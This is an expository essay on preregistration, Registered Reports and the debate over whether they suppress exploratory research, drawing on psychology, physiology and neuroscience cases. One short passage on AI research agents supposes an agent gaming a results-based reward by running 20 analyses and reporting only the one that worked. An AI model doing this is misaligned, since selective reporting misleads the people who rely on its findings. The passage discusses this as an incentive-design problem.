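# Exploratory research under preregistration and results-blind review, in human science and for AI research agents

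## How results-blind review works, and what counts as exploratory research

Preregistration means depositing a time-stamped plan for a study, with its hypotheses, methods and analyses, before anyone collects or sees the data. In results-blind review, a journal, funder or other judge decides whether to accept or reward a study without knowing what it found. The best-known form is the Registered Report, a journal article that reviewers assess once as a plan and again as a finished text. Both practices developed around studies that test a stated hypothesis, but much research has none. Researchers also search data for patterns, follow up accidental findings, build instruments and work out theories. Scientists disagree about how well judging studies by their plans can serve this kind of work.

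The idea is much older than the current formats. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, trace it to the logician Charles Peirce, who argued in 1878 that a scientist should pose the hypothesis as a question before making the observations that test it. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed that editors judge studies by their procedures alone. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published articles on roughly this model for 17 years, until 1992, and hardly anyone outside its field noticed. Medicine meanwhile settled on registration without any promise to publish: a United States law of 1997 required it for clinical trials, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors had made it a condition of publication. Registered Reports in their present form started in 2013 at a few psychology and neuroscience journals.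 Chambers and Tzavella counted 295 journals that offered them, though only 81 had yet published a completed one. (Chambers chairs the format's steering committee, so he is not a neutral judge of its record.)

### The problems the schemes answer

Journals prefer positive results to null ones, and this publication bias distorts what readers see. Wicherts (2017), in *The Weak Spots in Contemporary Science (and How to Fix Them)*, cites a count in which more than 90% of articles in psychology and psychiatry reported support for their hypothesis, compared with 77% in the plant and animal sciences. He considers such rates too good to be true. Researchers also filter out some results before submitting an article to a journal. Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017), in *The Preregistration Revolution*, describe a sample of preregistered studies in which 70% of the published papers left out at least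 one outcome variable. The papers included 96% of the consistently significant findings but only 35% of the null effects.

HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", is a different fault, in which a researcher finds a pattern, composes a hypothesis that would have predicted it, and writes the article as though the hypothesis had come first. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot called passing off exploration as testing "a serious offense against the social ethics of science", but researchers can do it without intending to deceive, because people who know an outcome tend to believe they saw it coming. Nosek and colleagues give the example of a biomedical researcher who predicts that a treatment will "improve health", measures five outcomes, sees a benefit in one, and then decides that the prediction was about that outcome. According to Wicherts, around 30% of psychologists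 admit to HARKing in anonymous surveys.

Even a researcher who sticks to one hypothesis can usually test it with many defensible analyses. The researcher has to decide which participants to exclude, how to treat outliers and missing values, how to compute the main score and which other variables to adjust for. Wicherts and his co-workers identified at least 15 such choices in a typical psychology experiment. With only two options per choice, there would be 32,768 possible analyses. This freedom is called analytic flexibility, and using it to hunt for a statistically significant result is called p-hacking. P-hacking differs from HARKing in that the researcher adjusts the analysis, rather than the hypothesis, in response to the data.

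Chambers and Tzavella trace much of this to what they call the results paradox. Scientists learn from the start of their training not to influence their results, but journals, funders and hiring committees reward results that are clear, novel and positive.

### Preregistration, step by step

To preregister a study, the researcher writes down the hypotheses, design, sample size and analyses, and posts the document to an independent registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov or the Open Science Framework, before looking at the outcomes. The registry preserves the document, sometimes under an embargo. When the study is over, the researcher reports every planned analysis, and readers can compare the article with the plan. In most cases nobody has reviewed the plan, and no journal has agreed to publish the study.

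Researchers often cannot follow their plans exactly. Nosek and colleagues imagine a psychologist, Jolene, who registers an experiment on 100 infants but manages to recruit only 60, and then finds that some of them fall asleep, which her plan does not cover. If she has not yet seen the outcomes, she can record the change without weakening the test. If she has seen them, the risk of bias is higher, but reporting the change lets readers judge it. Researchers can prepare for some surprises by registering a decision tree (if the scores follow a normal distribution, run this test, otherwise that one) or by scrambling part of the dataset so that they can see the shape of the data without seeing the answer.

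A researcher could still cheat by preregistering a sequence of exclusion rules and a plan to stop at the first one that gives a significant result. Anyone reading the registration could see this, but the resulting statistic would still be worthless. Nosek and colleagues conceded in 2017 that theory and some correlational evidence supported the claim that preregistered findings replicate better, but that there were not enough experiments to establish it.

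### The two stages of a Registered Report

A Registered Report adds peer review and a conditional promise of publication to preregistration. At Stage 1 the authors submit an introduction, a methods section with the full analysis plan, and any pilot data. Reviewers see no results because, in the standard case, the study has not begun. The *Reviewer and Author Guidelines*, a template that journals can adapt, direct reviewers to judge the importance of the question, the reasoning behind the hypotheses, and the soundness and feasibility of the methods. The plan must be detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the study exactly, and it must include checks that do not depend on the hypothesis. One such check is a positive control, which shows that the instruments and measures can detect an effect that ought to be there. For conventional significance tests, the template requires statistical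 power of at least 90%, which means at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of the target size if it exists.

Editors then reject the plan, ask for revisions or grant in-principle acceptance. This is a promise to publish the finished article whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan or justify their deviations, pass the quality checks and draw conclusions that the evidence supports. Under the minimum standard in the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, an online guide to the format, a journal may revoke the promise only for failures of quality assurance, failure to follow the plan, or problems of reporting that the authors cannot resolve. (Software engineering also has a weaker version, continuity acceptance, under which the study may proceed but reviewers still judge the finished paper on its content.)

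After receiving this promise, the authors deposit the approved plan in a repository and run the study. Under the template, any deviation from the plan, however small, could lead to the loss of their acceptance, so they must consult the editors as soon as something unforeseen happens. Editors may allow a minor change, but a substantial one requires the authors to withdraw the manuscript and start again with a new Stage 1 plan. If they withdraw altogether, the journal lists the study in a public section called "Withdrawn Registrations", which makes it harder to hide a disappointing result.

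At Stage 2 reviewers receive the whole article: the introduction and hypotheses, unchanged except for small corrections and verb tense, plus the results, the discussion and links to the data, materials and laboratory log. They check whether the quality tests succeeded, whether the authors followed the procedure and whether the conclusions follow from the results. They may not reconsider whether the study was worth doing or take into account the novelty or importance of the findings. Rejection at this stage is rare. Chambers and Tzavella put the rate at zero for three journals where Chambers handles the format.

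Authors may report unplanned, exploratory analyses at Stage 2 in a separate part of the results, and reviewers assess whether those analyses are justified, sound and informative. Stage 1 plans usually may not include exploratory analyses. The template lists exploratory plans among the ten main reasons editors reject submissions before review, on the grounds that vague advance plans blur the line between what the authors predicted and what they came across. Under the template, an analysis that authors can plan precisely counts as confirmatory, and anything less precise has to wait until Stage 2.

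Chambers and Tzavella reserve the name "results-blind review" for a looser arrangement, in which the authors have already done the study and withhold the findings from editors and reviewers until acceptance. In the broad sense of the term, Registered Reports are results-blind too. The schemes protect against different things:

| Scheme | When reviewers judge the plan | Who knows the results when the journal decides | Problems addressed |
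|---|---|---|---|
| Preregistration alone | Usually never | Authors, reviewers and editors | HARKing, analytic flexibility |
| Review of a finished study with results hidden | After the study | Authors only | Publication bias |
| Registered Report | Before the study | Nobody | All of these |

Chambers and Tzavella cite a comparison in psychology in which 4% of ordinary articles failed to confirm their first hypothesis, compared with 56% of Registered Reports. They are cautious about the cause, because authors who know a journal will publish their results either way may choose riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract researchers who were already scrupulous.

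### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis that the researchers stated before they saw the relevant data. Exploratory research looks for patterns, hypotheses, phenomena or methods without a fixed hypothesis. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, reviewed definitions from psychology, biology, medicine, education and linguistics and found broad agreement on what separates the two. In confirmatory work, the hypothesis determines the design, and the researchers deliberately restrict their own freedom. Exploratory researchers use that freedom to increase their chance of finding something unexpected, and they can use any data. One study can contain both kinds of research. Exploratory research can also be planned in advance. Chambers and Tzavella mention a marine biologist who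 measures fish, plankton and organic matter to assess the health of an ecosystem, and who can specify every measurement beforehand without predicting the results.

The case for keeping the two apart rests on simple probability. The null hypothesis is the assumption that there is no effect. A test at the 5% level will wrongly report an effect in 5% of the cases where the null hypothesis is true, so it correctly reports nothing with probability 0.95. For 20 independent tests of true null hypotheses, the chance that all 20 report nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. Hence

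$$P(\text{at least one "finding"}) = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

A researcher who looks for 20 effects, none of which exists, has about a 64% chance of "finding" at least one. With 200 tests the chance exceeds 99.99%.

Suppose the researcher turns the one significant result into a hypothesis. Repeating the same test on the same data can't check the hypothesis, because the researcher chose it for passing that test and it is certain to pass again whether or not it is true. On fresh data, a false hypothesis would pass only 5% of the time. The fresh data can come from a new study or from a holdout, a portion of the data that the researcher set aside before exploring.

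Wicherts shows how persuasive a chance pattern can be. He simulated 500 days of measurements from random noise and found a clear, highly significant spike around day 148. Within a few moments on Google, he found an explanation in Shakespeare's Sonnet 148, which is about love distorting what the eye sees.

When the number of tests is known, the standard correction is to divide the significance threshold by that number. In the example, requiring a p-value below 0.05/20, or 0.0025, brings the overall chance of a false finding back to about 4.9%. In exploration the number is usually unknown, and counting the analyses actually run is not enough, because a researcher may run only one analysis but would have run a different one if the data had looked different. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this a "garden of forking paths". An exploratory finding may still be true, but its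 p-value no longer measures how surprising the result is.

### Four kinds of exploratory work

Exploratory projects differ in what a researcher could write down beforehand, so an argument about preregistration that holds for one kind may fail for another.

Of the kinds of exploratory research, open-ended search of data fits the 64% calculation most directly. The researcher has a rich dataset, or a large space of possible experiments, and looks for whatever stands out. Dirnagl (2020), in *Preregistration of exploratory research*, describes biomedical discovery as a virtually unbounded landscape of possible mechanisms, targets, drugs and doses. A plan for such a search can specify where the researcher will look and perhaps how, but not what they will find.

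A chance discovery is a finding nobody was looking for, often made in a study with another purpose. Wicherts gives the example of Viagra, whose effect emerged as a secondary outcome. Researchers can't plan for a specific chance discovery, so it matters whether their plan leaves them free to notice one and change course.

Method or instrument development produces a tool, such as a measurement technique or a statistical procedure. Lange and colleagues separate the creation of a method, which involves informal trial and error, from later evaluation of how well it performs. That evaluation can be confirmatory, for instance when a study tests whether one existing method beats another on a specified class of datasets. But they class the first evaluation, in the article that introduces the method, as exploratory.

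Theory building produces an explanation or a model. It can start from published results and may need no new data, in which case there is no significance test to bias. The circularity remains, though, because a theory built to fit known results gains little support from fitting them. In Dirnagl's view, exploratory biology mainly generates theories about mechanisms, and confirmatory studies must then weed out the false ones.

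Real projects mix these. Dirnagl describes biologists who begin with a hypothesis and a tentative plan but, through luck and new information, reach an unexpected result by an unforeseen route. Chambers and Tzavella accept that this limits their own format, which they say is not meant to make purely exploratory science more robust or transparent.

### Why the question arises for research agents

A research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments, analyses the results and writes them up with little supervision. Whoever trains or deploys one has to decide what to reward. Rewarding good results recreates the results paradox and invites gaming, which means meeting the letter of a reward rule without serving its purpose. For instance, an agent could run 20 analyses and report the one that worked, and the other 19 may use almost no resources. Rewarding a sound question and a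 sound plan, whatever the results, follows the logic of in-principle acceptance and removes that particular incentive. But it has the same difficulty with exploration as Registered Reports, because an agent in the middle of an open-ended search has no precise plan to reward. Proposals to split an agent's work into exploratory and confirmatory phases still need another basis for rewarding the exploratory phase.

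## The view that fixing plans in advance suppresses discovery

Some scientists think preregistration not only suits exploratory work poorly but also leads to fewer discoveries, because researchers who have committed to a plan have less freedom and less reason to pursue anything outside it. Physiologists debated this in *Experimental Physiology* in 2025 and 2026, and their exchange includes most of the objections that critics in other fields have raised.

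### The exchange in *Experimental Physiology*

The journal's senior editors invited the opening editorial, in which Christensen, Haugegaard and Jakobsen (2025), in *Role of prespecified analysis plans in physiological research*, urged physiologists to adopt a habit from clinical trials. Trial statisticians write a statistical analysis plan, which specifies how they will analyse each outcome, before data collection closes. They often draw the tables and figures in advance too, with empty cells, so that nobody can quietly drop an inconvenient row later. Christensen and his co-authors made allowances for exploration. The plan for an exploratory trial could set out general principles only, and they doubted the value of ranking outcomes in advance where the study's aim did not call for it. They did not expect the journal to make such plans mandatory soon. (Two of the three regularly work with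 companies that run trials under contract, and they disclosed this as a possible intellectual conflict of interest.)

A year later, three Copenhagen physiologists replied in *Prespecified analysis plans are not suitable for exploratory experimental physiology research* (Richter, Kiens and Mackey, 2026). They argued that the proposal would "kill exploratory experimental studies in humans", and in animals and cells as well. They say basic physiology mostly generates hypotheses, and its outcomes should be unpredictable. Their best example is omics, techniques that measure thousands of genes, proteins or metabolites in a sample at once. Omics researchers choose their outcomes and form their hypotheses after seeing the data, which Richter and colleagues regard as the purpose of the method. They agree that too many findings fail to replicate, and propose that researchers reproduce a new finding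 within the same study, in a second cohort or a different experimental setup.

Two replies followed in June 2026. Rasmussen, Bailey and Stewart (2026), in *Transparency as the foundation of discovery*, wrote from the journal's perspective and denied wanting all physiology preregistered. They asked only that authors who write that a study "demonstrates" or "establishes" something show that they fixed the main outcomes and analyses before looking at the data, and that everyone else use more tentative language. Christensen, Haugegaard and Jakobsen (2026), in *Why reporting requires more than findings*, were harsher. They warned that running many analyses and reporting only the favourable ones may count as falsification, and as fraud if deliberate. They also suggested that researchers might hold back early findings until they have confirmed them, as companies do until they have filed a patent.

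By then the two sides disagreed about less than the word "kill" implies. Nobody had proposed an immediate mandate, and the critics had accepted that a new finding needs checking on fresh data. But the critics do have reason to worry about the advice to hold findings back, because other laboratories can't follow up a surprising result they haven't heard of.

The complaint is about as old as the Registered Report. In 2013 Chris Chambers and Marcus Munafò, with more than 80 signatories, published an open letter in *The Guardian* asking journals to accept papers on the strength of their designs. The neuroscientist Sophie Scott (2013) replied in *The pre-registration of study designs will constrain the scientific process* that many studies in her field do not set out to test hypotheses. She objected to treating hypothesis testing as the only correct way to do science, and feared that scientists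 would come to denigrate "the vast majority of great research". She also predicted that reviewers who could not see results would rely on the authors' reputations, which would disadvantage junior scientists. Dorothy Bishop, blogging as deevybee (2013), replied in *Why we need pre-registration* that many participants in the debate seemed not to have read the proposals. Three years later, the virtual reality researcher Mel Slater (2016) was still arguing, in *Pre-Registration of Analysis of Experiments is Dangerous for Science*, that the practice would harm science without solving any crisis.

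Critics make four claims, some better supported than others: that nobody can write a plan when the outcome is unknown, that a plan discourages researchers from following up surprises, that reviewers and readers mark down unplanned findings, and that researchers must do the paperwork even for studies that gain nothing from it.

### Whether anyone can write the plan

Researchers can plan a study without knowing its result. An omics researcher may be unable to name the outcome variable in advance, because nobody can say which of several thousand proteins the eventual article will be about, but much else is settled before the first sample is taken. For example, *Divergent skeletal muscle metabolite exchange*, a 2026 metabolomics study, examined how one-legged resistance exercise alters the substances that muscle takes up and releases 24 hours later, compared with the unexercised leg. The researchers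 could have registered that question, the comparison and the time point without naming any metabolites.

So a researcher can plan the search but not the finding. Planning the search helps only so far. Suppose a laboratory compares 5,000 proteins before and after a training programme that in truth changes none of them. With the usual 5% threshold, the laboratory should expect 250 false "changes". A registered plan tells readers how many proteins the laboratory tested, so they know to be suspicious, but it can't tell them which changes are real. Now suppose the laboratory tests those 250 proteins again in a second cohort:

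$$5000 \times 0.05 = 250 \qquad\qquad 250 \times 0.05 = 12.5$$

About 12 of the false leads would pass again by chance, or about 6 if the laboratory also requires the change to go in the same direction both times. The remedy Richter and colleagues prefer would remove more than 95% of the false leads.

The critics' alternative works only if the laboratory fixes the list of proteins and the test before opening the second cohort's data. A team that searches the second cohort as freely as the first, and counts any loosely related protein as a replication, gets much less protection. The alternative therefore includes a small confirmatory plan, which the researchers write halfway through the study instead of at the start. Rasmussen and colleagues ask for much the same in omics when they call for researchers to separate discovery clearly from validation.

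Other exploratory work has far less structure than this. In *Why Preregistration Makes Me Nervous*, a 2016 column, Susan Goldin-Meadow, then president of the Association for Psychological Science, wrote that she felt "a moment of panic" when she first heard of preregistration. She had since come to see its uses, but she still worried about its effect on research that precedes any hypothesis. Following the psychologists Paul Rozin and Solomon Asch, she argued that scientists should discover a phenomenon, describe it properly and find out how general it is before looking for its causes. Her example was Jean Piaget, whose observations of how children come to understand the world have held up across cultures and generations, although other psychologists have seriously challenged his explanations. She thought he could not have preregistered those first studies.

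Steve Lindsay, the editor of *Psychological Science*, disagreed in a comment under the column. He imagined the young Jane Goodall registering a plan to go to Gombe, watch chimpanzees unobtrusively and take notes, with no set measures or predictions. He argued that even a plan this vague would later remind her and her reviewers that she had started without a hypothesis. Rozin replied that this would not work for him, because he often changes his mind about what he should be looking at. He added that the first study after the exploratory stage, the natural one to preregister, usually turns out to be a pilot, even though it wasn't meant to be.

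Lindsay is right that anyone can write such a registration. It would stop Goodall from claiming a prediction she never made, and Rozin could change his mind freely without breaking it. But it would give a reviewer almost nothing to assess, so no journal could sensibly promise publication based on it. The claim that the plan can't be written is therefore a weak objection to plain preregistration but a strong one to Registered Reports, which require precise plans. Some advocates of preregistration accept much of this. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* agrees that preregistration may be less useful while scientists are still guessing, and its main concern is that readers will mistake the guesses for strong evidence.

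### Whether a plan discourages following up surprises

In 2013, the cognitive scientist Sebastiaan Mathôt argued on cogsci.nl that preregistration assumes science is always confirmatory, when researchers sometimes stumble on things. As an example, he described a study in which he and his colleagues tracked people's eye movements over photographs and, on half of the trials, altered the picture according to where the person was looking. The alteration did not have the predicted effect, but they noticed something unexpected and statistically very reliable in the unaltered control trials. Mathôt took the logic of preregistration to mean that the study was now worthless and that using the data for anything else bordered on fraud.

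In *For Preregistration in Fundamental Research*, the pseudonymous blogger Neuroskeptic answered that Mathôt had made two discoveries, the failed prediction and the new effect, and should publish both, with the second labelled as incidental. Neuroskeptic was correct about the rules, since even Registered Reports allow unplanned analyses. But researchers act on what they think the rules are, and Mathôt's reading seems common.

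Spitzer and Mueller (2023), in *Registered report*, surveyed psychologists about preregistration in late 2021. They emailed authors found through article databases and a preregistration registry, and advertised on mailing lists and social media. They received 472 usable responses, 289 of them complete, mostly from Europe and North America. Among 94 respondents who had never preregistered, 54% worried about low flexibility and 47% feared being unable to change a design that did not work. Among 190 who had preregistered, only 15% reported trouble with inflexible analyses and 14% had needed a design change they could not make.

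The gap suggests that the fear is exaggerated, but it doesn't prove it. People presumably preregister the studies that suit the practice best, and those who most need to improvise may still be among the ones who have never tried. The sample also probably leans towards preregistration. About 62% of the respondents recruited outside the registry had done it at least once, whereas an earlier count found a preregistration statement in only 3% of 188 psychology articles from 2014 to 2017. (These figures measure different things, some years apart.)

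Mathôt's surprise came from data already on his computer, so he could analyse them later, label the result exploratory and lose nothing. The case is harder when an experimenter can make use of a surprise only by changing the experiment on the spot.

### Hubel and Wiesel's fishing trip

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel shared a Nobel Prize in 1981 for work on how the cortex processes vision, and an accident in 1958 got that work going. Rousselet, Hazell and colleagues (2019) promote Registered Reports in their editorial *Promoting and supporting credibility in neuroscience*, but they also count Hubel and Wiesel's work among the best exploratory research in their field, and quote Hubel's description of it as "by and large a huge fishing trip". Enough of the history survives to consider what a registered plan would have changed at each step.

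Hubel (1981) recalled in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* that he began at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research by developing a tungsten microelectrode and a technique for recording with it. He also built an advancer to move the electrode. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *David Hubel* (2024), he needed so many versions of the advancer that he learned to operate a lathe and made them himself. A preregistered plan would have been useless for this tinkering, and the usual preregistration schemes don't require one.

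When Hubel and Wiesel started working together in 1958, they knew enough to write a respectable plan. As *Circuits and Synapses* recounts, they could build on earlier studies of cells in the retina and on Hubel's preliminary work on the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Those cells responded well to small spots of light and dark. The obvious plan was to record from single cells in a cat's visual cortex, show the cat spots, and map where in its field of view a spot made each cell fire. Registering this plan would not have delayed them. But the cortical cells did not respond to the spots. *The life of the cortical column*, a history of the research, notes that Hubel and Wiesel reported these negative results a year later, so the null finding reached readers without registration.

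The discovery came by accident, after they had been recording from one cell for several hours. When they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the projecting instrument, the cell "went off like a machine gun" over the loudspeaker. The Scientist's *A Serendipitous Shadow Brought the Brain's Visual Pathways to Light* describes how they retraced their steps and realised that the cell was responding to the faint shadow of the slide's edge, not to the dot. No plan could have predicted this, and most plans would not have prevented it. But a sampling scheme with a fixed number of minutes per cell might have prevented it, because they would have moved on to another cell hours earlier.

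A plan could have done the most harm in the minutes that followed. According to an account in Scientific American, they could often hold a cell for only a few minutes, or perhaps an hour or two, before it died or slipped off the electrode, so they had to drop the spots and investigate the slide at once. Under plain preregistration they could have done so and reported the change afterwards. Under the Registered Report template they would have had to consult the editors first, and they would have lost the cell before getting a reply. They could have tried again with other cells only if they already knew what to try, which they learned by repeating the event on this one.

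Once Hubel and Wiesel suspected that cortical cells respond to edges, a plan for the next batch of cells would have been little burden, but it would not have added much either. An experimenter who can make a cell fire by moving a slide, and can do it again a minute later, hardly needs a p-value. By contrast, nobody can tell by looking which of the 250 faint leads in the protein example are real. Critics who cite great discoveries in defence of omics are partly relying on the credibility of effects that were obvious once someone had seen them.

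The discovery was also less unexpected than the story suggests. In his earlier recordings at Walter Reed, Hubel had noticed that some cells that did not respond to a flashlight did respond when he moved his hand in front of the cat, and that some of these responded best to one direction of movement. A thoughtful plan in 1958 could have included moving objects. Historians also remember this unplanned search because it succeeded. The case shows one way a binding plan can obstruct a discovery, but not how often that happens, or how many striking signals other laboratories pursued for months without result.

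### Whether reviewers and readers mark down unplanned findings

Researchers who feel free to follow up a surprise may still expect to be punished for it later. In ScienceNews.dk's *Health research at a crossroads*, Erik Richter says that reviewers check a submitted article against the primary outcome in its registration. If the team did not achieve that outcome, or abandoned it for something more interesting, he says the results cannot be published. Richter is an interested party and gives no count of such rejections.

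His opponents concede something close to it, however. Rasmussen and colleagues write that researchers are often pressured to name a "main" finding in exploratory manuscripts and frame it as a test, and that without this framing the manuscripts may be hard to publish in high-impact journals. They blame the expectations of editors, reviewers and readers, and think preregistration relieves the pressure by giving exploratory analyses an honest label. This is plausible if reviewers respect the label, but if they treat it as a mark of inferior work, it will do the damage that Scott predicted.

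Spitzer and Mueller's survey used open questions that show how many psychologists raise this concern. In answers about the drawbacks of preregistration, 13 of 182 responses (7.14%) mentioned "perceived devaluation of exploratory research". In answers about the long-term negative consequences of making preregistration mandatory, 32 of 241 (13.28%) mentioned "discouragement of exploratory research". The quoted phrases are labels used by the two coders who sorted the answers into themes.

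These percentages count only the people who raised the point unprompted, and more would probably have agreed with it if asked directly. However, respondents mentioned time (43% of responses on drawbacks) and loss of flexibility (18%) far more often. The two questions differ in wording as well as in whether preregistration is compulsory, so the rise from 7% to 13% is only weak evidence that a mandate would alarm people more.

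The survey records opinions about devaluation, and Richter's account is one man's experience. Neither compares how reviewers rate the same finding with and without an "exploratory" label, which would be the most direct test of the claim. Such a test would also have to measure reviewers' trust in the finding separately from their judgment of whether it is worth publishing. Reviewers are right to trust a p-value less when the authors came across it in a search, so the critics should object to reviewers who conclude that the finding is therefore not worth publishing.

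### Whether the paperwork is wasted

Of the four complaints, the one about bureaucracy has the best-documented cases, though it sounds the least principled. It concerns trial registration more than analysis plans. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose rules many medical journals follow, defines a clinical trial as any research that assigns people to a health-related intervention in order to observe health-related outcomes. A study of how running affects the muscles of healthy volunteers fits that definition. The researchers must name primary and secondary outcomes in a trial registry beforehand, even if they are measuring thousands of molecules and do not favour any of them. Richter reports that journals have declined to consider his group's work because it was not registered, although an ethics committee had approved it.

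According to Helmholtz Munich's *Exploratory physiological experiments are not clinical trials*, he and three co-authors protested in a 2024 letter to *Cell Metabolism*, supported by 95 scientists. Practice since then looks inconsistent. The researchers behind the metabolomics study of one-legged exercise declared that it was mechanistic physiology, not a trial, and published it unregistered. Another 2026 article, *A supine exercise program linking trunk stability with lower extremity coordination*, reports two experiments on healthy young adults. The researchers had also thought the rules didn't cover their work, but they registered both experiments after finishing, to satisfy reporting standards. Registration at that point makes a study easier to find but can't prevent HARKing or selective analysis, so the critics are right that in this case it added paperwork without protecting against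 bias.

In the survey, 45% of the respondents who had preregistered complained that it took very long, but the benefit psychologists named most often was help with planning the study (42% of 190 responses). James Bilzon, who led one of the first Registered Reports in physiology, says in The Physiological Society's *Experimental Physiology publishes one of the first registered reports in physiology* that the advance statistical review was "particularly critical and supportive" and led his team to adjust its recruitment and analysis. His team was running a trial of exercise training in people with spinal cord injuries, so his experience is weak evidence about open-ended searches.

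Richter and colleagues also argue that registration fails even in clinical trials, where it is compulsory. They cite an estimate that at least a quarter of trials in some clinical fields are problematic or entirely made up. Rasmussen and colleagues reply that preregistration targets undisclosed flexibility in analysis and was never meant to stop fabrication. That reply seems sufficient, and the estimate also doesn't compare registered trials with unregistered ones.

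The remedy that Richter and his co-authors propose in their 2024 letter is narrower than the rhetoric of 2026. They propose that journals adopt the European Union's definition of a clinical trial, or that the editors' committee replace "health outcomes" with "disease outcomes" in its own definition. Either change would exempt most diet and exercise studies in healthy people from trial registration, but journals would still have to decide whether to ask those researchers for some other kind of plan.

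## The view that registration leaves exploration free and makes it honest

Defenders of preregistration think the critics have misread the rules. A researcher who registers a plan promises to run certain analyses and to tell readers which ones were planned, but remains free to run any others. Neuroskeptic's answer to Mathôt relied on this reading. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek and colleagues likewise wanted to separate predictions from later explanations, and thought science needed both.

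### What the rules permit

The *Reviewer and Author Guidelines* give authors "complete flexibility" in Registered Reports to run unregistered analyses and report findings they came upon by chance. Authors must carry out every registered analysis, but they may add any number of others under the exploratory heading. They can also explore before the registered study by running pilot experiments. The journal publishes these with the finished article and keeps them distinct from the registered study.

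Suppose an article reports one registered test and 20 unregistered ones, all of effects that do not exist. The registered test has a 5% chance of a false positive, however many other analyses the authors tried. The other 20 together have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Readers who can see the labels know which figure applies to which result. Without the labels, the authors could present a false positive as the planned test and leave out the rest.

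According to Chambers and Tzavella, Stage 2 reviewers may suggest extra exploratory analyses, but authors need to run them only if they want to draw conclusions that go beyond the registered ones. Without this further protection, a reviewer who disliked a result could keep asking for new analyses until the result no longer held.

Defenders claim that registration restricts what researchers may call a test, not what they may do. This is true of plain preregistration but only half true of Registered Reports. Under Registered Reports, researchers may analyse the data as they please, but they may not freely change the experiment, which Hubel and Wiesel needed to do.

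The labels also keep authors honest only if somebody can check them. Chambers and Tzavella cite a 2018 count in which only half of 70 journals offering Registered Reports required authors to make the accepted plan public. By the time of their own review, 87% of 213 journals did. They also cite findings that many Registered Reports were too vague for readers to identify the specific hypotheses, so readers couldn't tell whether the authors had changed them.

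Even experts get this wrong. *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, discusses the retraction of a paper whose authors included the executive director of the Center for Open Science. The stated problems included choosing outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data, which he had spent years warning against. One retraction is weak evidence of how often this happens, but it suggests that someone needs to compare the article with the plan even when its authors believe in the labels.

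### Jacobs on the standing of exploratory work

The political scientist Alan Jacobs (2019) argues in *Of Bias and Blind Selection* that registration could raise the standing of exploratory research by making such research harder to pass off as testing.

He starts from the preferences of editors and reviewers, who favour strong results over weak ones and tests over exploration. Anyone can claim to have tested a hypothesis, and readers have few ways to check. Researchers who arrived at an idea by exploring therefore have good reason to write it up as a test, and readers end up underestimating how much knowledge comes from exploration. If registration became common, an unregistered claim to have tested something would convince fewer people, so researchers would gain less by presenting exploration as a test. More of them would then describe their exploratory work as exploratory, and readers could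 see how much it contributes.

Jacobs reviewed 58 qualitative and mixed-method articles published in leading journals in 2015. None reported a null finding on a primary hypothesis. Only one drew attention to an observation at odds with its conclusions, and none of the mixed-method articles found that the statistics and the case evidence disagreed. Honestly reported tests would surely show more failures. But the count doesn't show whether authors presented exploration as testing or ran real tests and left out the failures, and only the first practice hides exploration.

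The last step of the argument is the weakest. If gatekeepers prefer tests, exploratory work currently does better disguised as a test than it would if labelled exploratory. If registration removes the disguise but the preference stays, exploratory papers become easier to recognise and to reject, which is roughly what Scott feared in 2013. Jacobs could answer that editors will never learn to value exploratory work if they rarely see it openly labelled. He may be right, but his reviews of published articles measure how biased the literature is and how much of it researchers could credibly have registered, not how editors would respond to openly exploratory work.

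He also asks how reviewers can judge a study's contribution without knowing what it found, and suggests that they consider how much they should expect to learn from it. His version is Bayesian, meaning that reviewers start from their present beliefs and work out how far each possible result would move them. For example, take a reviewer who thinks a hypothesis has a 50% chance of being true, and a test that detects a real effect 90% of the time and reports a nonexistent one 5% of the time:

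$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.95$$

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{negative}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.10$$

Either result would teach the reviewer a lot, so if the question matters, the study is worth accepting before anyone runs it. But the reviewer can only judge this from a hypothesis and a list of possible results, and a researcher starting an open-ended search has neither.

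### Whether permission amounts to reward

Critics can accept everything in the guidelines and still object that exploration goes unrewarded under them, because in-principle acceptance depends only on the registered part. The Center for Open Science itself says the format is designed to "reward" good practice in testing hypotheses, while "allowing" authors to report serendipitous findings.

A researcher with a precise but fairly dull hypothesis can obtain a promise of publication before collecting any data, while one with a rich dataset and no hypothesis has to finish the work and hope that an ordinary journal accepts the results. If the first researcher finds something surprising, the journal will publish it, but the surprise does nothing to secure acceptance and can't easily become the main point of the article. Chambers and Tzavella tell authors to weight their conclusions towards the confirmatory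 results. They also ask Stage 1 reviewers to check that authors have kept discussion of exploratory analyses to a minimum, so that nobody later mistakes those analyses for planned ones.

The best reply is that the promise of publication protects exploration as well. Chambers and Tzavella cite an analysis of 296 hypotheses in 127 Registered Reports, in which about 60% of the results were null. With an ordinary article, researchers whose prediction has failed are tempted to build the paper around whatever else they found and to make it sound more certain than it is. Researchers whose paper has already been accepted can report the failed prediction, describe any unexpected pattern and admit their doubts about it. They can then use the pattern as pilot data for their next Stage 1 plan. Exploration can therefore be rewarded, but only in the next study, and only if the researchers turn the finding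 into a test that reviewers approve.

This reply works for exploration that accompanies a test. It offers much less to someone developing an instrument, or to an omics laboratory with no prior interest in a particular protein. Such researchers could qualify by adding a hypothesis they don't much care about, but that would recreate the pressure to name a "main" finding that Rasmussen and colleagues deplore.

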